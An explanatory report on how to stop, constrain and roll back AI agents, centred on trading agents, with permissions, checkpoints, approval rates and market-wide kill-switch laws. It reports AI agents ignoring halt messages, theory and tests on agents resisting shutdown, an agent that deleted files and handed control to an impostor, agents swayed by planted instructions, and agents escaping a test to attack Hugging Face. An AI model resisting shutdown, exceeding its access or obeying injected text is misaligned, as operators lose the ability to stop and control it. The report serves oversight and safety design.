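An agent told to stop and tidy up may not comply. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and sent them a halt message after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini continued in all 40 runs, including 20 in which they acknowledged the message. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs. In a separate test on six models, software outside the model that ended the run when it detected the message worked all 120 times. When the halt depended on the model's cooperation,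 it worked 23 per cent of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may comply more often, but a firm would have to test each new model to find out.

Theory also gives reasons for caution, because interruptions can distort what programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Suppose a trading program can choose strategy A, which earns 10 points if it finishes, or strategy B, which earns 6. Supervisors halt A half the time, and it then earns nothing. A learning method called Sarsa calculates A's value from what the program actually did next, so A averages 5 points and the program learns to choose B to avoid being interrupted. Another method, Q-learning, uses the best next step available, even if a supervisor prevented it, so it still values A at 10 points.

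In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that interruptions do not bias Q-learning in the long run, as long as the program can still explore enough. Sarsa must be modified to have the same property. The result concerns how a program learns from interruptions. It doesn't cover an agent that already has a goal and can work out that being stopped would prevent it from reaching that goal.

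Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2025) examines how an agent's preferences can give it a reason to interfere with its stop button. A firm's agent that prefers finishing a trade to being stopped has a reason to make it less likely that anyone will press the button, while one that prefers being stopped has a reason to get someone to press it. An agent that was exactly indifferent would have neither reason, but a slightly more profitable trade could end its indifference. In Perez's summary, Thornley's three theorems show that agents meeting conditions that seem modest will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Patience and the ability to distinguish between similar outcomes make an agent useful, but they can also strengthen this incentive.

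The theorems do not prove that today's agents have such preferences. In tests, some models have resisted being stopped, though Perez notes that the scenarios were artificial and do not show how common such behaviour is. Either way, it is safer to put the stop in software that the agent cannot change. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends this for kill switches.

### Permissions that expire

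The agent can act only while other systems accept its permissions. The firm could give it a temporary digital key that allows trading in one account for 15 minutes, and renew the key for as long as the task is going well. After a stop, the key and every copy of it expire on their own, so the firm does not have to find each sub-agent and scheduled program first.

In fifteen minutes, though, an agent that sends one order a second could send 900. The firm therefore also needs a way to revoke the key at once, which works only if the broker checks for revocation whenever an order arrives. A broker that checks only the key's signature and expiry time would keep accepting the revoked key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for checking permission at every tool call, not just at the start.

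*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for a simulated service to check single-use approvals. When the service checked only the signature, an agent reused a spent approval in both attempts. When the service kept a list of spent approvals, it rejected every reuse.

Sub-agents should have their own keys. According to *Authorization Architectures*, each agent in a well-designed system passes on less authority than it has. The firm's news-reading agent, for example, does not need the power to trade. Cancelling the main agent's key should also cancel every key derived from it.

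Revoking a key can make matters worse if it is the only way into the account, because the firm could then not cancel the open order or place the hedge. The firm needs a second key, which the agent cannot use, for those two tasks.

### Limits and graduated steps

Spending limits need to cover an agent's total spending as well as each order, as in the example of the repeated $100 purchases on Robinhood. *Authorization Architectures* identifies limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in the field. Adding up the dollars spent in one account is easy, but measuring the combined effect is harder if the agent uses several brokers or if the harm consists of many small disclosures of a customer's data.

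The firm does not always have to choose between letting the agent run and ending the task. It can take smaller steps first.

| Step | What it means for the trading agent | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | One order a minute instead of one a second | The agent is unusually active, but there is no clear fault |
| Narrow | The agent may sell or hedge but not buy | The position is close to its limit |
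| Pause | Nothing new happens until a person decides | An order does not seem to match the instruction |
| Isolate | The agent loses access to the web and other accounts | It may have read hidden instructions |
| Terminate | The firm revokes the keys and ends sub-agents and scheduled programs | The agent has caused serious harm, or smaller steps have failed |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that lets operators combine different ways of intervening in a task. A person who is asked to review a suspicious action can narrow the agent's permissions instead of ending the task. If nobody answers in time, the software can undo the agent's work.

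Early steps are useful because agents often go wrong gradually. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. Four steps would give the employee four seconds to react at one order a second, or four minutes at one order a minute.

The software also has to check who is asking for the stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command should therefore come through an authenticated channel, and it should not by itself give anyone the power to delete records or transfer control. An unnecessary slowdown or pause usually does little harm, so a firm can let more people slow or pause an agent than terminate it or sell its positions.

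### Restoring an agent to an earlier point

Many agent toolkits save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state at a given moment. If the agent makes a mistake or crashes, the software can return it to a checkpoint and try again. This works well for a draft or a file kept in the same system, but restoring the agent's state does not change a bank's records of payments the agent has already made.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The software returns it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so it pays Bob again. Banks can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the model writes a new number each time, so the bank accepts the second transfer as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000. With a simulated bank, this happened in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one.

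Zheng's group found reports of problems with repeated or leftover actions in all twelve agent systems it surveyed, including emails sent twice and cards charged repeatedly. The group proposes software that would compare each new request with a record of earlier ones, but has not yet built it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule for retries. The software should repeat an action only if there is evidence that it did not happen the first time, if repeating it would have no further effect, or if the receiver will discard duplicates. In Bob's case, conventional software could create the reference number once and store it outside the checkpoint. The second request would carry the same number, and the bank would recognise it.

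### Holding actions back until the task is complete

It is often easier to delay an action than to undo it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then sends a confirmation email. Their software treats each action according to how far it can be undone:

1. The agent reserves the flight, hotel and car straight away, because it can cancel them later, though the hotel may charge a fee.
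2. The software holds the email, because nobody can recall it once it has gone.
3. If all three bookings succeed, the software sends the email.
4. If one fails, the software cancels the others and deletes the email.

Mohammadi's group tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks, with a 30 per cent chance of a fault at every tool call. Agents using it completed 57 per cent of the tasks without leaving stray or duplicate changes, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for most other methods. Replaying the task from a checkpoint achieved 53 per cent, a difference of only one task out of 30. The stronger evidence for holding actions back comes from a separate test with emails, in which Atomix sent all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. This safeguard works only if someone has correctly marked emails as irreversible.

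Waiting until the end also lets the software check the task as a whole. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a password-like key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a company chat. Each step looks normal, but together they could reveal the key. In tests on 45 workflows that led to a forbidden action, Cordon caught all of them before the action took effect, while methods based on existing defences caught 14.

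Trades are harder to hold back than emails because prices change during the wait. The software could prepare the share purchase and the hedge, check them together and send both within a second, but it could not guarantee that both would go through. If the futures exchange rejected the hedge after the firm had bought the shares, the firm would again own $1 million of unhedged shares. Atomix has the same limitation when it releases irreversible actions on two different systems.

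A holding period is more useful for payments. A one-day wait would probably have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens. Similarly, an overnight hold on large transfers to new recipients would let a bank's customer cancel a transfer without having to recover any money.

### Compensating for actions that nobody can reverse

When an action cannot be reversed, the agent's operator can take a second action that offsets it. In 1987, database researchers worked out a method for this called a saga. Each step of a task has a compensating action, and if the task fails, the software carries out the compensating actions in reverse order.

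*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that use compensating actions to undo an AI agent's work. In SagaLLM, a language model writes these actions before the task begins. In STRATUS, a separate "undo agent" keeps a list of the actions taken and undoes them in reverse order. A language model that misinterprets a task could also get the undo steps wrong, so a person or conventional software should check the compensating actions for large trades.

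Undoing a trade in reverse order can itself be risky. If the firm had completed both parts of its trade, it would buy back the futures first and then sell the shares, leaving the shares unhedged in between. Closing both parts in small matching portions would avoid most of that risk.

Compensation also doesn't restore the original position. If the firm sells its shares after the 3 per cent fall, it gets $970,000, less costs, for shares that cost $1 million. Someone has to bear the $30,000 loss, and resolving a dispute about who should pay will depend on the agent's log.

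Research on undoing agents' work is still sparse. Of 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offered any way to roll back an agent's actions, and even fewer dealt with outside effects such as payments.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Until such tools are common, much depends on people noticing mistakes in time. The best data on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Blockchain News reported that the figure was more than 40 per cent after about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

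People seem to move from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. On complex tasks, the agent also paused to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This style of supervision suits a programmer sitting at the screen, but is less suitable for a customer whose agent trades at night. Mistakes are also harder to reverse in trading, because a trader cannot return to an earlier price the way a programmer can usually restore earlier code.

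Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its requests to take a particular action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, it replaced one approval request with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which the system would not carry out. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A Citigroup trader similarly dismissed a long list of warnings.

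An automatic check by another AI model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the automatic check missed, which hardly justifies interrupting someone dozens of times a day. However, Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. The automatic check also missed about one dangerous command in nine, which would be too many if each could sell a customer's entire portfolio, so a spending limit would still be necessary.

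### Asking fewer and better questions

Approval requests may work better when they cover a whole plan rather than a single action. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. The gap suggests that users read plans before answering, but it does not prove that they notice dangers more easily in a plan, because some may reject a plan only because they want a different design.

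Letting users write rules in advance is a less promising alternative. In the first 94 valid submissions to a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that the rate of blocking actions that went beyond the task was 25 percentage points lower among people who wrote their own permission rules than among people who approved actions as they arose. The rule-writers also approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. This second comparison is less reliable, because the rule-writers were asked only about actions that their rules had left open.

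The content of an agent's request for approval also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information, such as a program's name but not what the program would do to the files.

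Asking the investment firm to approve "Run hedge_trade.py" would be just as unhelpful. It would be better for the agent to ask once, before the first purchase. The request would show that the agent will buy $1 million of bank shares and hedge them in portions of $100,000, and what the firm's software will do with the position if someone presses stop. The employee could then correct the plan before the firm buys any shares.

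## Powers to stop many AI agents at once

An investment firm can stop its own agent, but it can't control the agents of thousands of other traders, which may run on the same few models and react to the same news in the same way. Portfolio insurers had the same problem in 1987, when they all sold at once.

### Do AI agents copy one another?

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested for herding among AI agents by having them trade in a repeat of a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals. Each trader receives a private signal that is usually right about whether an asset will be valuable, and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who gets a favourable signal but sells because others are selling is herding.

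Hansen and Lee gave four language models the same task. The models followed their own signal in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. They let other people's trades override it in 0 to 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals, and when they did, they usually traded against the crowd.

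Ignoring a private signal is sometimes the best choice, because earlier trades can reveal what other people know. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximise profit, the models sometimes herded where this was profitable, though not readily. They also made very few rational decisions when a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, presumably because their training data associates green with good. Agents that share such a bias could all make the same error without copying one another.

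Hansen and Lee's experiment did not test the effects of many firms using the same model, which they left to later research. They note that they were not modelling a realistic market.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. The study measured how similar the models' trades were after removing the part explained by the price gap. More capable pairs of models traded more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so traders might gain little safety by using models from several AI companies.

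The paper uses a standard formula to show why this matters:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one model's unexplained trading, ρ is the average correlation between models, and N is the number of models. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. If ten models were independent, the variance of their average would be about 0.002. At the measured correlation, it would be about 0.011 for ten models and 0.010 for a thousand.

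The evidence that capability drives the correlation is fairly weak. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations.

Acting alike can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for an asset whose value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The AI agents could see an estimate of that value, and as they replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the value more closely.

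The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Suppose the value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100. An agent that trusts the estimate buys, but one that cuts it by a quarter values the asset at $90 and sells. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral.

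The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether agents obey instructions planted in what they read. This danger is still realistic, since one hoax can reach thousands of agents. But the simulation had no informed human traders. In a real market, a hedge fund that knew the asset was worth $120 would buy it from the agents at $100, which would limit the fall in price.

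### Can a mix of models prevent a bubble?

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a simulated market with six agents and 50 periods. In each period the agents predict the next price. The software adds a dividend of 3 to their average prediction and divides the sum by 1.05 to get the current price. If everyone predicts 60, the price is 60, the asset's true value. If everyone predicts 200, the price is 193, so high predictions are largely self-fulfilling.

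When trading with copies of themselves, some advanced models settled on the true value, while others produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. In mixed markets, the same group of models could settle near 60 in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next, with no outside shock. Sometimes only a minority of the agents in these mixed markets came from models that formed bubbles when trading with their own copies.

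The advanced models did not reliably stabilise these markets, partly because the agents earned money for predicting the price, whatever the asset was worth. Suppose five agents keep predicting 200. If the sixth keeps predicting 60, the price is about 171 and the sixth earns nothing. If it predicts 192, the price rises to 192 and it earns the maximum. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to reason about the other agents in this way, which raised its profits and made prices more volatile.

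These results seem to contradict Hansen and Lee's suggestion that AI agents could lead to fewer bubbles, but much of the difference comes from how the studies were designed. Hansen and Lee gave each agent private information worth trusting, while Saxena and colleagues rewarded agents for anticipating the crowd. Neither study rules out the danger that Ross's group found, because agents that ignore one another will still sell together if they all believe the same false report.

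In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran simulated markets with agents built on fourteen models. The agents tended to expect recent price movements to continue. Bubbles shrank when prompts were designed to suppress such habits and grew when prompts were designed to encourage them. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require "cognitive guardrails" in prompts. A broker could add these to the agents in its own app but could not control the prompt of an agent that a customer brings from elsewhere.

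Simulations can show how a crash might happen but not how likely it is, which depends on how much money agents control, how many of them read the same sources, and who trades against them. So far, agents control only small sums, at least on Robinhood.

Professional firms also limit their AI's autonomy, although nearly half of the firms in one survey had generative AI in production (Lyudvig, 2026, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*). Human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Cryptocurrency may change sooner. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics company Nansen, predicted that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). Both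 the traders and Svanevik have an interest in their own forecasts.

### Guardrails for a whole market

The Bank of England takes the risk of herding seriously, although its Financial Policy Committee said in April 2026 that firms were not yet using AI agents in ways that threatened the whole system. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank was responding to members of Parliament who had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach.

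In her June speech, Breeden said that regulators now have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the combined behaviour of many models, as well as whether each firm uses its own model well. She thought it unrealistic to have a person approve every action. Such approval would also be a weak defence against herding, because a customer who approves the sale of $5,000 of shares cannot see that 50,000 other customers are approving the same sale.

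Breeden said the Bank's research could explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. It could also explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals. The research includes Project Logos, which the Bank is running with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market for comparing portfolio managers built on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and for finding conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and does not appear to have published any results.

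Other regulators have focused on how each firm uses AI. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Breeden was less sure that such rules would remain sufficient, because they were not written with autonomous agents in mind. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that wide use of AI could make markets move together more. In June 2026 it consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. The board cannot make binding rules or halt a market.

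A market-wide guardrail could act in several places.

| Where the stop happens | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | All trading in a share or market | Also stops people and programs that are working properly |
| Broker or exchange, using labels on orders | New orders from one model | Needs reliable labels, which most markets lack |
| AI developer | Every agent that uses its hosted model | Also cuts off harmless uses, and misses copies that firms run themselves |
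| Data centre | Everything running there | Stops unrelated services and may miss the same model running elsewhere |

Regulators or exchanges could stop AI agents most precisely if each order carried a label showing which model was behind it. India's identifiers for algorithmic orders do part of this, but an identifier for a customer's trading program does not necessarily reveal which language model the program uses. If 10,000 customers write their own programs around the same model, an exchange may see them as separate traders and be unable to tell that they share a model.

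A venue can sometimes stop a group of agents without knowing where they came from. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, but that OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. Similarly, exchanges only need to recognise what is happening on their own systems to halt trading.

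### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez tried to answer this with 1,400 reports from the public AI Incident Database. After Perez had set the categories, two language models from different companies separately coded each report, following written rules. They removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of those incidents, or about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping centre and then resumed its patrol. Perez counted this as an incident with no stop, even though the centre withdrew its robots within days.

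Of the 241 stops, 76 were private withdrawals, 58 government agency orders, 41 court orders and 34 cut-offs by infrastructure providers. Only 32 used a technical stop built into the system, which is what people usually imagine when they hear "kill switch".

Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, somebody had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible, but the legal or institutional authority to stop the system was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126.

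The balance varied greatly with the type of harm and system.

| Incidents with a missing element | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92 per cent |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90 per cent |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83 per cent |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20 per cent |
| Systems that do not act as agents | 467 | 71 | 87 per cent |
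| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58 per cent |
| Autonomous agents | 5 | 30 | 14 per cent |

A trading agent that loses money causes economic harm and is also autonomous, so the table supports opposite conclusions about it. The last row is a poor guide to markets, because 23 of its 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Nobody had built a reliable way for the shopping-centre robot to detect a child, but brokers and exchanges can already block orders. Markets more likely lack a way to identify orders from a faulty model and an agreement on who may block them.

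The study is also limited because its database contains reported failures and so misses many successful stops. If Citi's controls had blocked its entire mistaken basket, the public might never have heard of it. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes only the incidents in the database, not AI in general.

The two coding models agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on whether and how a stop occurred, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Corrected for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Perez resolved disagreements using rules fixed in advance, and also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, correcting five. The error rate across the whole collection may be lower because Perez chose difficult cases, but the corrections show that both models can make the same mistake.

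The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. Perez did not measure agreement on it, and the coding rules treated the spread of deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, even though nobody can reliably screen out such content. A different rule would have classified many cases as technical gaps. The finding that most recorded systems kept running is much more certain.

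### What governments can already stop

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies. Seven have binding rules on stopping AI systems: the EU AI Act, a Californian law on AI transparency, two Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system while it is running, and these would be awkward to use in a market crash.

In the EU, the company using a high-risk AI system controls its stop button, and no public authority can order the company to use it. In South Korea, a central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. This power would not cover a fall in share prices. Vietnam's authorities have a broader power to require a temporary suspension when necessary.

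The European Commission could affect many agents at once by using Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power might remove a faulty model from the market, but the Act does not connect it to what exchanges and financial regulators do in a crash.

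Perez's survey leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving, so it omits the European rules that require trading firms and exchanges to have kill switches. The figure of seven in forty therefore understates how much law markets have on stopping automated systems, but most of that law deals with one firm or one exchange at a time.

#### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

In June 2026, the American government effectively stopped Claude Fable 5, a widely used AI model, for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released the model to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to a related model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

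The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It trained a filter to block the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

The episode had nothing to do with markets, but it shows that a stop aimed at one group can also affect people far outside it. An investment firm in Chicago whose trading agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model because of a rule about foreigners, and would have needed another way to manage any half-finished trades.

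### Two proposals for emergency shutdowns

Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed powers to shut down AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu and introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems in them. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists it among the amendments for debate on 16 June.

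| | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment | Order to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A secretary of state | Commerce Department |
| Evidence | The secretary determines that a listed type of incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI helped cause a system failure or breach with catastrophic risk | A way around the safeguards, with no detailed public finding |
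| Appeal | To the secretary, and to a federal appeals court | To the High Court, but only over enforcement action | No specific route announced |
| Restart | No rule | Incident report and preventive measures first | In stages, after a new safeguard |

#### What would trigger a shutdown

The American bill lists four kinds of incident. One is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown system, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill mainly covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

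A crash would fit awkwardly into this list. Suppose thousands of agents correctly follow their instructions and all sell on bad news. Prices collapse, but the agents' conduct may not count as unintended because each did what its owner asked. A loss-of-control scenario does include a system that acts against its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", with no minimum amount of damage, so one agent that sold a pension fund's shares by mistake might qualify. A secretary could therefore lack the power to stop a damaging mass sell-off but have the power to intervene in a single error that the broker could handle.

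The British trigger is also a poor fit because it requires a security or operational compromise of a computer network, and a market can crash even when all the computers are working properly.

Both procedures also look too slow. The worst of the 2010 flash crash was over within minutes. A minister who had to establish what was happening, consult colleagues and contact an AI company would probably act only after prices had recovered. These powers are better suited to a dangerous system that keeps running for hours or days.

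#### How a company could challenge the order

Under the American bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. The secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense when the system may still be dangerous. The bill should then set an expiry date, because otherwise a mistaken order could remain in force while the court considers the appeal. The bill requires the company to preserve the model and its records, which would help the court, but it does not specify what the company must prove before switching the model back on.

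The British amendment covers restarting in more detail. Data centres would need procedures for reporting the incident and preventing a repeat before they could reopen. The minister would have to explain the shutdown to Parliament within seven days. The High Court provision covers action against an operator suspected of breaking the regulations, such as closing its premises, but does not mention the original shutdown order. An operator that obeyed immediately would probably have to challenge the order through ordinary judicial review.

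Neither proposal gives a trader who loses money because of a shutdown any right to challenge it. Under the British proposal, the High Court could order compensation, but only the operator or provider could apply. An investor whose agent stopped halfway through a trade would have to look for a claim under other law.

### What a wrongful stop would cost

Suppose 2,000 investment firms use agents built on the same model, and each firm has bought $1 million of shares but not yet hedged them. The government then shuts the model down because of a false alarm, leaving the firms with $2 billion of unhedged shares. If prices fall 5 per cent before the firms can act, they lose $100 million, the amount of damage that would justify a shutdown under the American bill.

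The shutdown could cause part of that fall. Some of the agents would have been buying, and their orders would disappear just as other firms hurried to sell. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, agents with accurate information kept prices close to true value, so removing them could make prices less accurate. A circuit breaker is less likely to have this effect because it stops buyers and sellers together and lets both return at a known time.

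A government could limit the harm by starting with smaller steps. Under the American bill, the secretary would consider slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. A similar step in a market would be to block new purchases by the affected agents but let them sell what they own and complete hedges. This would require the labels on orders that most markets lack, and advance agreement between AI companies, brokers and exchanges. A hedge prearranged in conventional software would still work after the model was stopped.

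The threshold for intervening should depend on how much harm a mistaken intervention would do. A mistaken 15-minute trading halt is an inconvenience for most investors, so an automatic price trigger is acceptable. Shutting down a model used by thousands of firms can do far more damage, so it should require evidence that the model itself is causing the danger and that a market halt would not be enough.

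### RealPage: limiting software that many firms share

Courts can also restrict what a shared system does without switching it off. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords, many of whom compete for the same tenants. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued the company, arguing that the software used landlords' private data to help them keep rents high. They said that sharing private data through a common supplier could have much the same effect as an agreement on rents between competing landlords, which competition law prohibits.

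The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. It agreed that:

- its software would not use competitors' private data when calculating a rent;
- it would train its models only on private data that was at least 12 months old;
- it would remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts or brought competitors' prices into line;
- a court-appointed monitor would check that it complied.

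Such a settlement becomes a court order once a judge approves it. One order to the supplier changes the software for every landlord who uses it, so the government does not have to pursue each landlord over the same feature. Landlords can keep using the software, so a mistaken restriction would do less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

If one company supplied trading agents to many competing firms, a similar rule could stop the supplier from using one firm's unfinished orders to advise another. The rule would not prevent all herding, because agents can reach the same decision from public news alone. Hansen and Lee distinguish herding from collusion, in which traders coordinate to raise their profits.

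The process was also slow, taking fifteen months from the lawsuit to the proposed settlement. Trading agents that act alike could do their damage in an afternoon. A court can correct a design that keeps causing harm, but an exchange would still have to stop the agents' trading on the day it happens.
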